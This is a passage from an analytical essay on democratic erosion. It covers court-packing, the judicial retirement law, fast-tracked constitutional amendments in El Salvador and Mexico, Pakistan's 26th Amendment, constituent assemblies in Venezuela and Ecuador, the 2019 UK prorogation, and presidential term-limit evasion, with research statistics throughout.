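On 31 August the Assembly turned to the lower courts, passing a law that made judges retire at 60 or after thirty years of service. It covered about a third of the country's judges. Those who wanted to stay on needed permission from the Supreme Court, which the governing party had just filled. The law left the government with some two hundred posts to fill, which made this part of the takeover much more work than the rest. Dismissing the Constitutional Chamber had taken one vote and a handful of willing replacements.

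Three days later, on 3 September, the new Constitutional Chamber ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row. Six articles of the constitution indicated otherwise, and in 2014 the chamber had held that a former president must sit out two full terms before running again. Olmedo explains that the new judges reasoned that the ban applied to the previous president and not to the one in office. Bukele won the election in February 2024 and began a second term that June. If his party had waited for the dismissed judges' terms to end, it would probably not have had a majority on the chamber in time for that election.

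### Pakistan: a retirement date as a deadline

A judge's retirement can also make a government hurry. Until October 2024, Pakistan's constitution made the Supreme Court's most senior judge chief justice when the post fell vacant. Chief Justice Qazi Faez Isa was due to retire on 25 October, and Mansoor Ali Shah was next in line. In July, Shah had written a ruling that awarded extra parliamentary seats to the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan, depriving the governing coalition of its two-thirds majority.

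The government wanted to amend the constitution before Isa left. It lacked the votes in September, then bargained with a smaller religious party and gave up its plan for a separate constitutional court. Both houses passed the 26th Amendment during the night of 20 October. The amendment let a parliamentary committee choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges, and on 22 October the committee chose Yahya Afridi, who was third in seniority.

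If the vote had come a week later, Shah would already have been chief justice and could have stayed until he turned 65 in late 2027. The government would have had to remove him or wait about three years. The deadline made the government move faster, but it also strengthened the smaller party's position, since the government needed that party's votes within days. The concession lasted only until November 2025, when the 27th Amendment created the separate court after all.

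In November 2024 Parliament also used the simplest way to avoid waiting for vacancies, raising the maximum number of Supreme Court judges from 17 to 34. By the formula above, adding 17 loyal judges would produce a loyal majority even if 16 of the existing 17 were hostile.

### How often judges leave early

Cases like these attract attention because they are extreme. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán provide a broader picture by following 3,994 high-court judges, mostly in Latin America, between 1900 and 2021. In a typical year without a constitutional reform affecting the courts, a judge had about a 15 percent chance of leaving. This figure includes deaths and terms that ended on schedule. Staggered eight-year terms alone would cause 12.5 percent of judges to leave each year, and five-year terms 20 percent, so the average does not show that early removal was common.

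Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola found that yearly departure rates for supreme court justices ranged from 6 percent in the United States to 24 percent in Bolivia, El Salvador and Honduras. They also counted the years between 1900 and 2010 in which most of a country's supreme court left. There were none in the United States or Brazil, three in Costa Rica and 26 in El Salvador. Some of these departures were lawful, as in Honduras, where all the justices' terms ended together. Argentina is a clearer case of forced removal. Its justices have life tenure, but governments pushed out a majority of the Supreme Court seven times between 1947 and 1983.

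Judges tend to leave when their terms end, but they also leave when a government wants them gone. After controlling for other factors, Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola found that a judge's odds of leaving were about three times as high in the last year of a fixed term. The odds were a third higher in the first two years of a new administration, and roughly half as high for judges whom the current administration had appointed.

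Judges are often replaced during constitutional reforms. A judge's yearly chance of leaving rose from 15 percent to 28 percent when a reform weakened the courts, and to 21 percent when it strengthened them, for example by lengthening terms. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán argue that politicians use popular reforms as cover for appointing their own judges. In 1963 the Dominican Republic adopted a constitution that promised judges secure tenure, but only after the legislature had purged the existing ones. The same upheavals may cause both reforms and departures, but Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola's *Judicial Instability and Endogenous Constitutional Change* (2014) used a statistical model designed to account for such common causes and still found that constitutional change led to turnover.

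The evidence on whether longer terms protect judges is mixed. In the 2026 study, life tenure reduced the odds of departure by about 44 percent after the researchers controlled for the political situation, the appointment procedure and other features of the court. But judges who stay may have kept their seats by avoiding conflict with the government, so staying does not prove they are independent. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán also argue that life tenure gives presidents a stronger reason to attack a court, because a hostile majority has no fixed end date. By the same reasoning, doubling a fixed term would double the lawful wait for vacancies but also make it more attractive to get around that wait.

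Fixing a court's size in the constitution may also push governments to remove judges, since they cannot add seats. The odds of a judge leaving were about 37 percent higher on courts with a constitutionally fixed size, as one would expect if this happens. The study did not test staggered terms, so the case for them rests mainly on the arithmetic, which holds only as long as governments let judges finish their terms. Past purges suggest that they may not. In countries where judges have often left in large numbers, Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola estimate that a new president can be expected to displace about a quarter of the court.

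## Amendment procedures and legislative sessions

According to ABC News' *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term* (2026), the judges whom Nayib Bukele's party appointed in 2021 allowed him only a second consecutive term. To stay longer, he needed a constitutional amendment, and the amendment procedure normally included an election. His party followed that procedure once to abolish it, then changed the re-election rules in a single evening.

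### How constitutions slow their own amendment

Most amendment procedures require both a waiting period and the consent of others, such as a newly elected parliament, the voters or the states of a federation. Their refusal can stop an amendment, whereas the waiting period only delays it.

The Nordic countries require an election between two parliamentary decisions on a constitutional amendment. In Finland, parliament approves an amendment by a simple majority and leaves it until after the next election, when the new parliament can adopt it with two-thirds of the votes cast. The sitting parliament can adopt an amendment at once, also by two-thirds, if five-sixths of those voting declare it urgent. With all 200 members voting, the urgency motion needs 167 votes, so 34 opponents can force the government to wait for an election. Finland's parliament used this urgent procedure in 2018 to allow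 new laws on intelligence surveillance.

Sweden's constitution also requires at least nine months between the day an amendment reaches parliament and the election, unless five-sixths of the constitutional committee agree to a shorter period. Without such a rule, a government could hold parliament's first vote too close to the election for anyone to campaign on the amendment.

A referendum adds the time it takes to organize a national vote, which was only about three months in Venezuela in 1999 and Ecuador in 2007. Ratification by states takes as long as the slowest state whose consent the government needs. In the United States, where three-quarters of the states must agree, this can take years. Mexico requires only a majority of its state legislatures, and if one party controls most of them, they can all vote on the same day.

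All these procedures rely on opponents holding some of the votes. Finland's exception is hard to use because a single party rarely comes near five-sixths of the seats.

### El Salvador: obeying a delay to abolish it

Under Article 248 of El Salvador's 1983 constitution, an amendment needed a simple majority in one Legislative Assembly and two-thirds in the next. Assemblies sit for three years. In 2013 and 2017 the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber held that the first vote must come before the results of the election in between are final. The rule was meant to let voters read a proposal before choosing the deputies who would decide on it, the lawyer Daniel Olmedo explains in El Salvador Now's *Bukele's (First) Constitutional Reform* (2024).

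The old rule stopped many amendments. In April 2005 the Assembly approved a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, but the next Assembly did not ratify it, according to El Salvador Now's *Bukele's deputies unexpectedly approve express constitutional reform mechanism in El Salvador* (2024). Ana Figueroa, a deputy from Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, counted 14 amendments since 1983 that the following Assembly had ratified and 39 that it had not. Some of the 39 may have lapsed because deputies lost interest, but a failure rate of almost three-quarters suggests that the second vote was a real obstacle.

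The requirement that a new Assembly ratify amendments was also an obstacle for Bukele in 2021. His party had just won two-thirds of the seats, but a new Assembly could not ratify an amendment until 1 May 2024, after the presidential election due that February. An amendment could not have made him eligible in time, even if the constitution had not forbidden changes to the rules on presidential succession. The newly appointed judges took four months to rule that he could run again.

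The government prepared a large reform by the ordinary route. In September 2020 Bukele asked his vice president, Félix Ulloa, to lead the work. A year later, four working groups produced a draft that would have changed more than 200 articles. Presidencia de El Salvador's *Proyecto Reforma Constitucional* (2021) reports that this took thousands of hours. More than three years after the draft was finished, the government had still not sent it to the Assembly, according to El Salvador Now's *El Salvador Congress Ratifies Reform for Fast-Track Changes to Constitution* (2025). The amendments that mattered most for Bukele's hold on power changed only a handful of articles, so a faster way of drafting would have saved very little time.

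#### The first vote, April 2024

On 29 April 2024, at the last session of the outgoing Assembly, a Nuevas Ideas deputy asked to add an amendment to Article 248 itself to the agenda. The Assembly waived its normal procedure, debated for a few hours and passed the amendment with 66 of 84 votes, a little over 24 hours before its term ended.

The new text kept the old route and added a second one, which let the same Assembly approve an amendment and ratify it if three-quarters of the deputies voted for ratification. Figueroa called this "adding one more lock", and her colleague Christian Guevara said the party was respecting the rules of the game. Both remarks appear in El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress Amended Constitution Article 248 for Enhanced Legislative Efficiency* (2024).

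Adding a second amendment route cannot make a constitution harder to change, even if the new route requires three-quarters of the votes instead of two-thirds, because a government will use whichever route is easier. In the new Assembly, which had only 60 seats, the thresholds were 45 and 40 votes, so a party that could find five more votes no longer needed an election. Nuevas Ideas had won 54 seats on its own and had 57 with its allies, enough to meet even Finland's five-sixths threshold, which would be 50 votes in a chamber of 60.

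The party followed the text of Article 248, since two Assemblies would vote, but not the Constitutional Chamber's reading of it. The country had elected the new Assembly on 4 February, nearly three months earlier, and Olmedo writes that no party behind the amendment had mentioned it in the campaign. In 2021, the previous Assembly had installed the judges who might have objected.

#### Ratification, January 2025

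Because the election was already over, Article 248 delayed the amendment by only two days, from 29 April to 1 May, when the new Assembly took office. But the new Assembly did not ratify it until 29 January 2025. The party had the votes throughout those nine months, and no date prevented it from using them. It may have seen no need to hurry, since the next presidential election was not due until 2029.

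The Assembly approved the quicker amendment procedure by 57 votes to 3. The governing party argued that it needed the tools to respond to a rapidly changing world, and its deputy Caleb Navarro said the change would also make it possible to end public funding for political parties. Marcela Villatoro of the opposition party Arena told the majority that it was breaking the constitution's amendment process. In El Salvador Now's *The Constitution will become a mere law* (2025), constitutional lawyer Enrique Anaya observes that under the new text, one Assembly could approve and ratify an amendment with no minimum interval between the two votes.

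#### One evening, July 2025

Six months later the party made full use of that omission. On the afternoon of 31 July 2025 it brought a package of amendments before the Assembly, which had approved and ratified all of it by 9:57 that night, again by 57 votes to 3. Olmedo puts the process at three hours and 47 minutes.

The package removed the ban on consecutive re-election, so a president can run any number of times. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the runoff, so the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. A transitional clause ended Bukele's current term two years early, on 1 June 2027, and moved the presidential election to the same year as the Assembly and town council elections.

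After the first vote, the government had to publish an approved amendment in the official gazette before the Assembly could ratify it. Guevara held up two certificates stating that the gazette had published the texts that day. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) reports that the latest issue on the gazette's website was a week old, and that the new one had still not appeared by noon the next day. Publication is supposed to let people read an amendment before it becomes final, but nobody outside the chamber could have done so in the time available.

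The party said that the changes would cut the cost of elections and bring stability. Figueroa added that deputies and mayors could already run as often as they liked and that the presidency was the only exception. Villatoro said that democracy in El Salvador had died, according to Michigan Public's *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection, extends presidential terms*.

The table estimates what the party gained from the shortcut, assuming it had approved the same package on the same day under the old Article 248 and had kept its two-thirds majority at the next election.

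| | Old Article 248 | Amended Article 248 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | 31 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 |
| Election before ratification | Early 2027 | None |
| Earliest ratification | May 2027 | 31 July 2025 |
| Next presidential election | 2029 | February 2027 |

The old route would have taken at least 21 months longer. Ratification in May 2027 would still have let Bukele run for a third term in 2029, but it would have come too late to move the presidential election to February 2027. The shortcut therefore affected when Bukele could run again more than whether he could. He will face voters two years sooner, while he is still very popular, and could win a term that lasts until 2033. Prensa Libre's *Elecciones en El Salvador 2027* (2026) reports that the election is set for 28 February 2027 and that he is the favorite.

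The shortcut also spared the party from defending the package in a campaign, though doing so might not have been difficult. Bukele had won almost 85 percent of the valid votes in 2024, and Olmedo cites a survey in which 67 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him. But in the same survey, 58 percent thought that criticizing the president or the government was at least somewhat likely to have bad consequences for them, so polls may overstate how firm his support is.

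Article 248 still contained one barrier to the July package, a sentence banning any amendment to the provisions on alternation in the presidency. The party had left that sentence in place when it rewrote the rest, but the Assembly amended those provisions anyway. An absolute ban should in principle protect more strongly than any waiting period. But the same court had to enforce both the ban and the rule about voting before the election, and by 2025 it was no longer going to enforce either.

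The quick procedure has since become routine. In March 2026, 59 of the 60 deputies approved an amendment to permit life sentences on the same day the government's security cabinet presented it, with ratification planned for the following week (Aleman, 2026, *El Salvador approves a constitutional amendment to allow for life sentences*). Bukele signed the resulting reforms in April. They allow life sentences for people as young as 12 (WYSU, 2026, *Bukele signs reforms allowing life prison sentences for people as young*).

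### Mexico: ratification by the states in a day

Mexico has demanding formal requirements for amending its constitution: two-thirds of both houses of Congress and a majority of the 32 state legislatures must approve. In September 2024 the governing party, Morena, and its allies met both requirements in less than two weeks for an amendment replacing the country's appointed judges with elected ones.

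President Andrés Manuel López Obrador sent the judicial reform amendment to Congress on 5 February 2024, but his coalition lacked the two-thirds of seats needed to pass it. Harrison's *A Timeline of Mexico's Judicial Reform and Elections* gives the dates that followed. The coalition won the June election by a wide margin, and the new Congress took office on 1 September. The lower house passed the amendment on 4 September, and the Senate passed it on 11 September with 86 votes, exactly the number required. By the next day, 17 state legislatures had ratified it, which was enough. López Obrador published it on 15 September, two weeks before he left office.

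Mexico's judicial overhaul is close to a textbook case of a binding date. The government had a finished text seven months before it could pass the overhaul, because it lacked the votes and needed an election to gain them. It acted within days of the new Congress taking its seats. The election still left the coalition with 83 Senate seats, three short of what it needed. Two senators came over from another party, and Groppi (2024), in *Symposium on the Judicial Overhaul in Mexico Part 1*, describes the way the coalition obtained the third as "rather convoluted".

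Ratification by the states caused almost no delay in 2024. The president's party had proposed the amendment and, by Groppi's count, controlled 24 state legislatures, seven more than ratification required, so their votes were predictable. The requirement gives the states a say in changes to the federation, and it can slow a government down if other parties control the legislatures.

Court workers who opposed the amendment went on strike, and protesters forced their way into the Senate, which moved to another building and voted there. A judge ordered the government not to publish the amendment, but Verfassungsblog's *Mexico’s Constitutional Democracy Under Threat* (2024) notes that the government published it anyway. At the end of October, Congress and the states adopted another amendment, which bars legal challenges to constitutional amendments. President Claudia Sheinbaum, López Obrador's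 successor, signed it a day after the lower house voted, according to Mexico News Daily's *After another constitutional reform, what’s next for Mexico’s judicial system?*.

Carrying out the judicial amendment took much longer than passing it. The three branches of government had to draw up lists of candidates for hundreds of federal posts, and the electoral institute then had to design ballots that listed the candidates clearly. The timetable set the first judicial elections for June 2025, nearly nine months after the amendment's publication, and a second round for 2027.

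### Rules, habits and seats

Mexico's record also bears on the dispute over whether amendment rules matter. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton doubt that they do, and put more weight on what they call amendment culture, a country's shared attitudes to changing its constitution. Since attitudes are hard to observe directly, they used the amendment rate of a country's previous constitution as a proxy, and found that it predicted the current constitution's amendment rate better than the written procedure did.

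Mexico seems to fit this well. Groppi counts 258 reforms since 1917, about 2.4 a year, and describes a tradition of treating the constitution as an easily modified political document. El Salvador ratified 14 amendments in the first four decades of its constitution, about one every three years.

But Groppi also attributes the Mexican figure to the ease of amendment whenever the president's party controls Congress and the states. That could produce a high rate under one constitution after another, and Ginsburg and Melton's proxy for culture would then be measuring party dominance. Neither culture nor procedure alone easily explains the judicial amendment. The proposal was stuck in February 2024 but passed in eleven days that September, although culture and procedure were the same and only the balance of seats in Congress had changed.

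The average rate of constitutional amendment is a poor guide to how long a particular government will have to wait. It combines governments that had the votes with governments that did not, and it counts a technical correction the same as the end of term limits. The average can be consistent with a rule that stops most governments for years and a few not at all.

### Venezuela and Ecuador: setting the procedure aside

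Hugo Chávez and Rafael Correa each came to office without enough seats in Congress to amend the constitution. Both had promised voters a new one, and both called a constituent assembly, an elected body, to write it. Neither country's constitution provided for such an assembly.

Chávez won the Venezuelan presidency in December 1998. On 19 January 1999, before he took office, the Supreme Court ruled that a president could ask the public whether it wanted an assembly. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional history* notes that the court did not settle whether the constitution had to be amended first. The legal site Lawfare (2019) attributes the decision partly to political pressure, and says that Chávez took the ruling as a full endorsement of his view that the people could remake the government regardless of the constitution.

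He ordered the referendum on 2 February, the day he became president. On 25 April, 82 percent voted yes, with turnout below 39 percent. In July his coalition won about 95 percent of the assembly's seats. In August the assembly dissolved Congress and the state legislatures and suspended municipal elections. The Supreme Court upheld these measures in October, ruling that the assembly stood above the constitution. Voters approved the new text on 15 December, less than eleven months after the inauguration.

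Drafting took very little of that time. Twenty commissions wrote their parts in September, and another commission then had two weeks to combine almost 800 draft articles into a single text. Organizing votes took longer. The referendum was held 82 days after the decree, and the assembly was elected three months after the referendum.

Venezuela's constituent assembly replaced the whole electoral calendar, whereas an ordinary amendment changes one date at a time. The Congress elected in November 1998 for a five-year term lasted less than a year. The new constitution lengthened the presidential term from five to six years and allowed immediate re-election. In July 2000 the country held elections for all the main offices, which gave Chávez a fresh six-year term and his coalition a majority in the new National Assembly.

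The clash came sooner in Ecuador, where Correa took office in January 2007 and immediately called a referendum on an assembly. On 6 March the opposition majority in Congress voted to dismiss the president of the electoral tribunal, Jorge Acosta, for going ahead with the referendum (Lucas, 2007, *President Wants Dismissal of Lawmakers Enforced*). The next day the tribunal removed the 57 legislators, of 100, who had voted for the dismissal, ending a majority that could have held up the president for a full term. The day after that, police surrounded the Congress building to keep them out (Los Angeles Times, *57 legislators kept out of Ecuador’s Congress*).

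The referendum went ahead on 15 April, and 82 percent voted yes. Later that month the Constitutional Tribunal, a separate court, reinstated about 50 of the legislators, too late to stop the vote they had been trying to prevent. Correa called the ruling illegal. JURIST (2007), a legal news service, notes that his supporters by then dominated Congress.

Bypassing the amendment procedure does not always lead to erosion. Colombia also wrote its 1991 constitution through an assembly, and Brewer-Carías (2007), in *Constitution Making process in defraudation to the Constitution*, contrasts its democratic outcome with the years of conflict that followed in Venezuela. Braver (2016), in *Hannah Arendt in Venezuela*, rejects the idea that a people making a constitution must stand above all law, and defends an approach in which reformers use existing institutions, such as the legislature, in unconventional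 ways without abandoning them. On this view, treating the assembly as superior to every other institution did more damage in Venezuela than the decision to hold one.

Both cases suggest that a popular president can get around an amendment procedure in months. But a president cannot easily shorten the time needed to hold the votes that make the bypass look legitimate.

### Ordinary bills and fast-track procedures

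Ordinary laws also require waits, such as the days between readings, time in committee and periods for public comment. These waits are shorter than those for amendments, and a simple majority can often waive them. El Salvador's Assembly calls this a *dispensa de trámite*, or waiver of procedure, and used it for both votes on the July 2025 package. Amnesty International says Nuevas Ideas has pushed through many legal and constitutional changes by fast-track methods since it won control of the Assembly in 2021.

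A waiver might save a government with a disciplined majority a few weeks on a single bill, and little more on a batch of bills passed together. Opponents lose more, because a bill passed in a day leaves them no time to read it and explain to the public why it matters, even if the government would have won the vote a month later.

Holding a vote at night instead of the next morning can also prevent opponents from gathering outside the building or wavering legislators from hearing from constituents before voting, though it hardly shortens a process that has been months in preparation. El Salvador's Assembly finished with the July package shortly before ten at night, Mexico's Senate passed the judicial amendment in the early hours of the morning, and Pakistan's parliament adopted its 26th Amendment overnight.

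Researchers can measure fast-tracking fairly easily from parliamentary records, by counting the days between a bill's introduction and its final vote or calculating the share of bills that a government passes under urgent procedures. Unlike democracy scores, these measures do not depend on experts' general impressions of a country. But they give a budget correction the same weight as a law that abolishes a prosecutor's office, and they rise in any real emergency. A high figure is a reason to check which bills a government hurried through, but is not in itself a sign of erosion.

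### Closing parliament: the United Kingdom in 2019

Many governments can also influence when parliament sits. A parliament that is not in session cannot pass laws the government dislikes, question ministers or remove them.

In August 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament, which would end its session and suspend its work until the next one began. Prorogation normally lasts a few days, but this one was to last five weeks, from the night of 9 September to 14 October. Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and many members of Parliament wanted to prevent it from leaving without an agreement. Johnson said the government needed a new session for its domestic program. His critics said he wanted to leave Parliament too little time to stop him.

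Members who opposed the prime minister also moved quickly. They took control of the agenda in the House of Commons and passed a bill requiring him to ask for a later departure date unless Parliament approved a deal or agreed to leave without one. The shortened session gave them a deadline, but the bill was brief enough to clear both houses between 4 and 6 September. It became law on 9 September, hours before the suspension began.

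On 24 September all eleven Supreme Court judges who heard the case ruled that the prorogation was unlawful and had no effect, because it kept Parliament from doing its work without a reasonable justification. Members returned the next day. The government had tried to take away five of the eight weeks between the summer recess and the departure date, and the court restored almost three of them. The ruling left Parliament time to act before the departure date, whereas Ecuador's legislators won in court only after the referendum.

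## Elections and term limits

A government that wants to weaken democracy but needs more seats to do so has to wait for an election in which it could win them, as Mexico's governing coalition did before the 2024 election. The same election gives its opponents a chance to remove it.

### Upper houses that change a third at a time

A general election can give a party control of a lower house in a day. Many upper houses change more slowly because their members serve staggered terms. The United States and Argentina elect a third of their senators every two years, and France and Japan elect half of their upper houses every three. Upper-house members serve six-year terms in all four countries.

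India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha, has 245 members. The president appoints 12, and the legislatures of the states and some territories elect the rest to six-year terms. About a third of the seats come up every two years, and nobody can dissolve the house. Voters directly elect the lower house, the Lok Sabha, for at most five years. Most laws need the consent of both houses.

Suppose a party holds a share s of the upper house and wins a share w of the seats at each renewal. If the retiring members are divided among the parties in the same way as the whole house, the party's share after k renewals (up to three) is

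s + (k/3)(w − s)

A party that starts with a fifth of the seats cannot get a majority at the first renewal, since winning every open seat would bring it only to 47 percent. To have a majority after two renewals, it must win more than 65 percent of the open seats each time. To have one after three, it must win more than half each time. If the party took office just after a renewal, the third comes six years later, which is longer than the Lok Sabha's term, so it has to win another general election first.

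Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won a majority in the Lok Sabha in May 2014, when it held less than a fifth of the seats in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha. Together with its allies and friendly appointed members, it reached a majority there only in August 2024. The wait was longer than a six-year Rajya Sabha term partly because other parties governed several large states. Even a landslide in a state changes its Rajya Sabha delegation only gradually. The BJP won more than three-quarters of the seats in Uttar Pradesh's assembly in March 2017. Ten of the state's 31 Rajya Sabha seats came up for election a year later, and the party won nine, but the rest did not come up until 2020 and 2022.

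The government's lack of a majority in the Rajya Sabha did block some laws. In 2015 the government wanted to make it easier to acquire land for industry. It issued the change three times as a temporary ordinance, but could not get it through the Rajya Sabha and let it lapse.

But the government could bypass the Rajya Sabha with money bills, which are supposed to deal only with taxes and public spending. The Rajya Sabha cannot reject a money bill and must return it within 14 days. The speaker of the Lok Sabha decides which bills qualify. The government used this route in 2016 for a law on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and in 2017 for a package that created electoral bonds, which let donors give money to parties anonymously. The Supreme Court struck down the bonds in February 2024, nearly five years after the parties used them to pay for a general election.

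The government could also pass bills with other parties' votes. In the summer of 2019, still short of a majority in the Rajya Sabha, it relied on regional parties to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and to abolish the fixed five-year terms of the officials who hear freedom-of-information appeals. The chamber could therefore have delayed any of the government's bills by at most ten years, and most were delayed for much less time. A government can also erode democracy without passing a bill, for example by harassing journalists under existing laws. *State of the world 2023* (2024), a V-Dem study, finds that governments in declining countries attack freedom of expression more often than any other part of democracy.

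### How often declines reverse

In Zambia, the Patriotic Front began restricting free speech and assembly after it took office in 2011. In 2021 President Edgar Lungu looked secure, but he lost a scheduled election to the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema, and the country became more democratic again. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) call this a democratic turnaround, a term they apply whenever a substantial improvement begins within five years of the end of a decline.

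By this measure, 48 percent of the declines that began and ended between 1900 and 2022 turned around (98 of 204). Since the mid-1990s, the share is 70 percent (32 of 46). In 93 percent of all turnarounds, democracy returned to roughly its earlier level or rose above it.

The 70 percent figure probably overstates how often recent declines turn around, because it leaves out 40 that were still under way at the end of 2022. A recovery ends an episode, so quick reversals are counted sooner than long declines. If none of those 40 turned around, the recent share would be 37 percent. The figures also cover every kind of regime, and 54 of the 98 turnarounds began in countries that were already autocracies. Some turnarounds, such as Denmark's recovery after the German occupation, had little to do with elected leaders.

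Declines that begin in democracies have worse outcomes. Nord and Lindberg (2025) report in a policy brief that democracy broke down in 40 of the 49 such declines since 1994 whose outcome is known. The rate of reversal can still be high because democracy often returns after a breakdown, as it has in 54 percent of cases since 1994. Nord and colleagues found 44 turnarounds since 1900 that started in a democracy, and in 39 of them democracy broke down before it recovered.

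Recovery is also slower than decline. In the average turnaround, democracy declined for 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and then took 3.7 to recover. An election that eventually reverses the damage may therefore come too late to prevent most of it.

Elections are probably the most common way out of erosion by elected leaders, but nobody has reliably measured what percentage of reversals began with one. Nord and colleagues leave the causes of turnarounds to later research, though they chose the five-year limit partly because most countries hold at least one election in that time. According to Nord and Lindberg, when a declining democracy avoids breakdown, it is typically because voters remove the government, as they did in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023. They do not give a number, and they found only nine such escapes since 1900, eight of them in the last thirty years. In Corrales and Stokes's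 study, the closest thing to a count, most of the leaders who fell short of authoritarianism had lost an election or reached a term limit.

Even where an election ended a decline, the fixed calendar may not have been the cause. The end of India's 1975–1977 state of emergency is one of the turnarounds in the data. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had parliament extend its own term past March 1976, when it was due to expire. She then chose to hold an election in March 1977, misjudging the voters, and her defeat ended the emergency.

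A scheduled vote is also less useful to the opposition if the government controls how it is run. According to *State of the world 2023*, V-Dem's index of clean elections rose clearly in 23 countries and fell in 10 between 2003 and 2013, but rose in 12 and fell in 23 between 2013 and 2023.

### Term limits and how presidents get past them

A term limit sets a date by which a particular person must leave office, however popular they are. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* that such limits are unusually hard to ignore because anyone can see when the limit has been reached. China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution without amending it, but when Xi Jinping wanted to be able to stay past 2023, the Communist Party had the constitution changed first.

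A survey of countries that had presidential term limits at any point after 2000 found 234 occasions, up to August 2018, on which a president's last permitted term was due to end. Presidents made 60 serious attempts to get around the limit, and 40 succeeded. None of the 60 presidents ignored the constitution outright.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
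| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the leader can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Sixty attempts among 234 incumbents is 26 percent, although Versteeg and colleagues describe it as about a third, or about half excluding the most secure democracies. The success rate is also slightly uncertain, since Little and Meng's lower count of 34 may leave out the six attempts meant to benefit a past or future president instead of the sitting one.

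Amending the constitution is the most common method because it makes staying in office legal, but it needs a large majority and gives opponents something to organize against. President Frederick Chiluba of Zambia had an amendment drafted, then withdrew it the day before it was due in parliament because he thought it might fail. The other methods have been tried too few times for their success rates to be reliable. Versteeg and colleagues give two different rates for delayed elections, 100 percent in their table and about two-thirds in their introduction.

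A "success" may also be temporary, since it only means that the president stayed in office past the original date. Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of the Congo gained two years by delaying elections. But *Holding the Line*, a report by the US-based National Democratic Institute, notes that demonstrations, opposition in the senate and diplomatic pressure kept him from changing the constitution, and he stepped down in January 2019.

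However, the survey misses presidents whom the limit deterred from trying to stay in office. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but never tried because he knew it would fail. In the data, he looks the same as a president who was glad to retire.

More recent figures suggest that evasion remains common, mainly in countries that are not democracies. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), a Freedom House report, counts at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules on terms or benefited from such a change. More than 85 percent of those leaders govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. In Africa, evasion seems to have spread. Africa Center's *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) lists 14 countries whose leaders have stayed for more than two terms, and dates the change to 2015, after fifteen years of improving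 compliance. Little and Meng found no clear worldwide trend up to 2018, but a rise in one region could easily be hidden by a global average.

Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011) found in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* that leaders in established democracies nearly always obey term limits. The limits therefore hold best where other institutions are also strong, which makes it hard to say how much the limits themselves contribute.

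Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that a president is more likely to accept a term limit that requires a break between terms than one that forbids any return, and that the break gives other politicians time to build support. Russia shows that the break may achieve little. Vladimir Putin obeyed a limit of this kind in 2008 by becoming prime minister, and the presidential term was extended from four years to six before he returned to the presidency in 2012. Amendments in 2020 reset his count of terms, so he could stay until 2036.

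### Moving the election

A leader who cannot or does not want to remove a term limit can try to move the election earlier or later. El Salvador brought its presidential election forward to 2027, and at least four other governments have tried to move a national election since 2018.

#### Turkey, 2018

In April 2017, Turkish voters narrowly approved a system that abolished the post of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. Most of the change would take effect only after the next elections, which were due on 3 November 2019. On 18 April 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced that the elections would take place on 24 June instead, and parliament agreed two days later. He won and had his new powers by July 2018, about sixteen months earlier than originally scheduled.

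The early vote was legal, and even the main opposition party supported it. But it left opponents about two months to prepare, during a state of emergency, and the main opposition party had to lend 15 deputies to a new party, İYİ, to make sure İYİ could take part. The timing probably also helped Erdoğan because the vote came before the currency collapsed in August. His party lost local elections in Istanbul and Ankara the following spring, and he might have won less support in November 2019.

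#### Sri Lanka, 2018

Sri Lanka's constitution once let presidents dissolve parliament after a year. A 2015 amendment made them wait four and a half years from parliament's first meeting, unless two-thirds of its members asked for an election. On 26 October 2018, President Maithripala Sirisena dismissed the prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, and appointed former president Mahinda Rajapaksa. Rajapaksa could not secure a majority in parliament, so on 9 November Sirisena dissolved it, about sixteen months too early, and called an election for January.

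The Supreme Court suspended the dissolution four days later. Parliament met and voted against Rajapaksa, and on 13 December all seven judges who heard the case ruled that the president had violated the constitution. Wickremesinghe was prime minister again within days.

Later events are good evidence that the date was binding. Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency in November 2019 but faced the same parliament. The four and a half years ended at the start of March 2020, and he dissolved parliament on 2 March. His party won a landslide that August, and in October it passed an amendment that strengthened the presidency and cut the waiting period to two and a half years.

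#### Senegal, 2024

President Macky Sall of Senegal called off the presidential election of 25 February 2024 three weeks before the vote. He cited a dispute over how the Constitutional Council, the country's highest court on election matters, had chosen the list of candidates. Two days later, after security forces removed opposition deputies from the chamber, the National Assembly voted 105 to 1 to hold the election on 15 December and keep Sall in office until then.

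The Council annulled both decisions on 15 February. The constitution forbids any amendment to the length of a president's term, and the postponement would have lengthened Sall's. He then proposed a date in June, which the Council also rejected because his term ended on 2 April. The election took place on 24 March, a month late because of Sall's postponement, and an opposition candidate, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, won in the first round.

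#### Zimbabwe, 2026

Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms, so President Emmerson Mnangagwa had to leave office in 2028. In October 2025 his party, Zanu PF, resolved to keep him longer. On 7 July 2026 he signed an amendment that lengthens presidential and parliamentary terms to seven years, moves the 2028 elections to 2030, and has parliament, instead of voters, choose the president.

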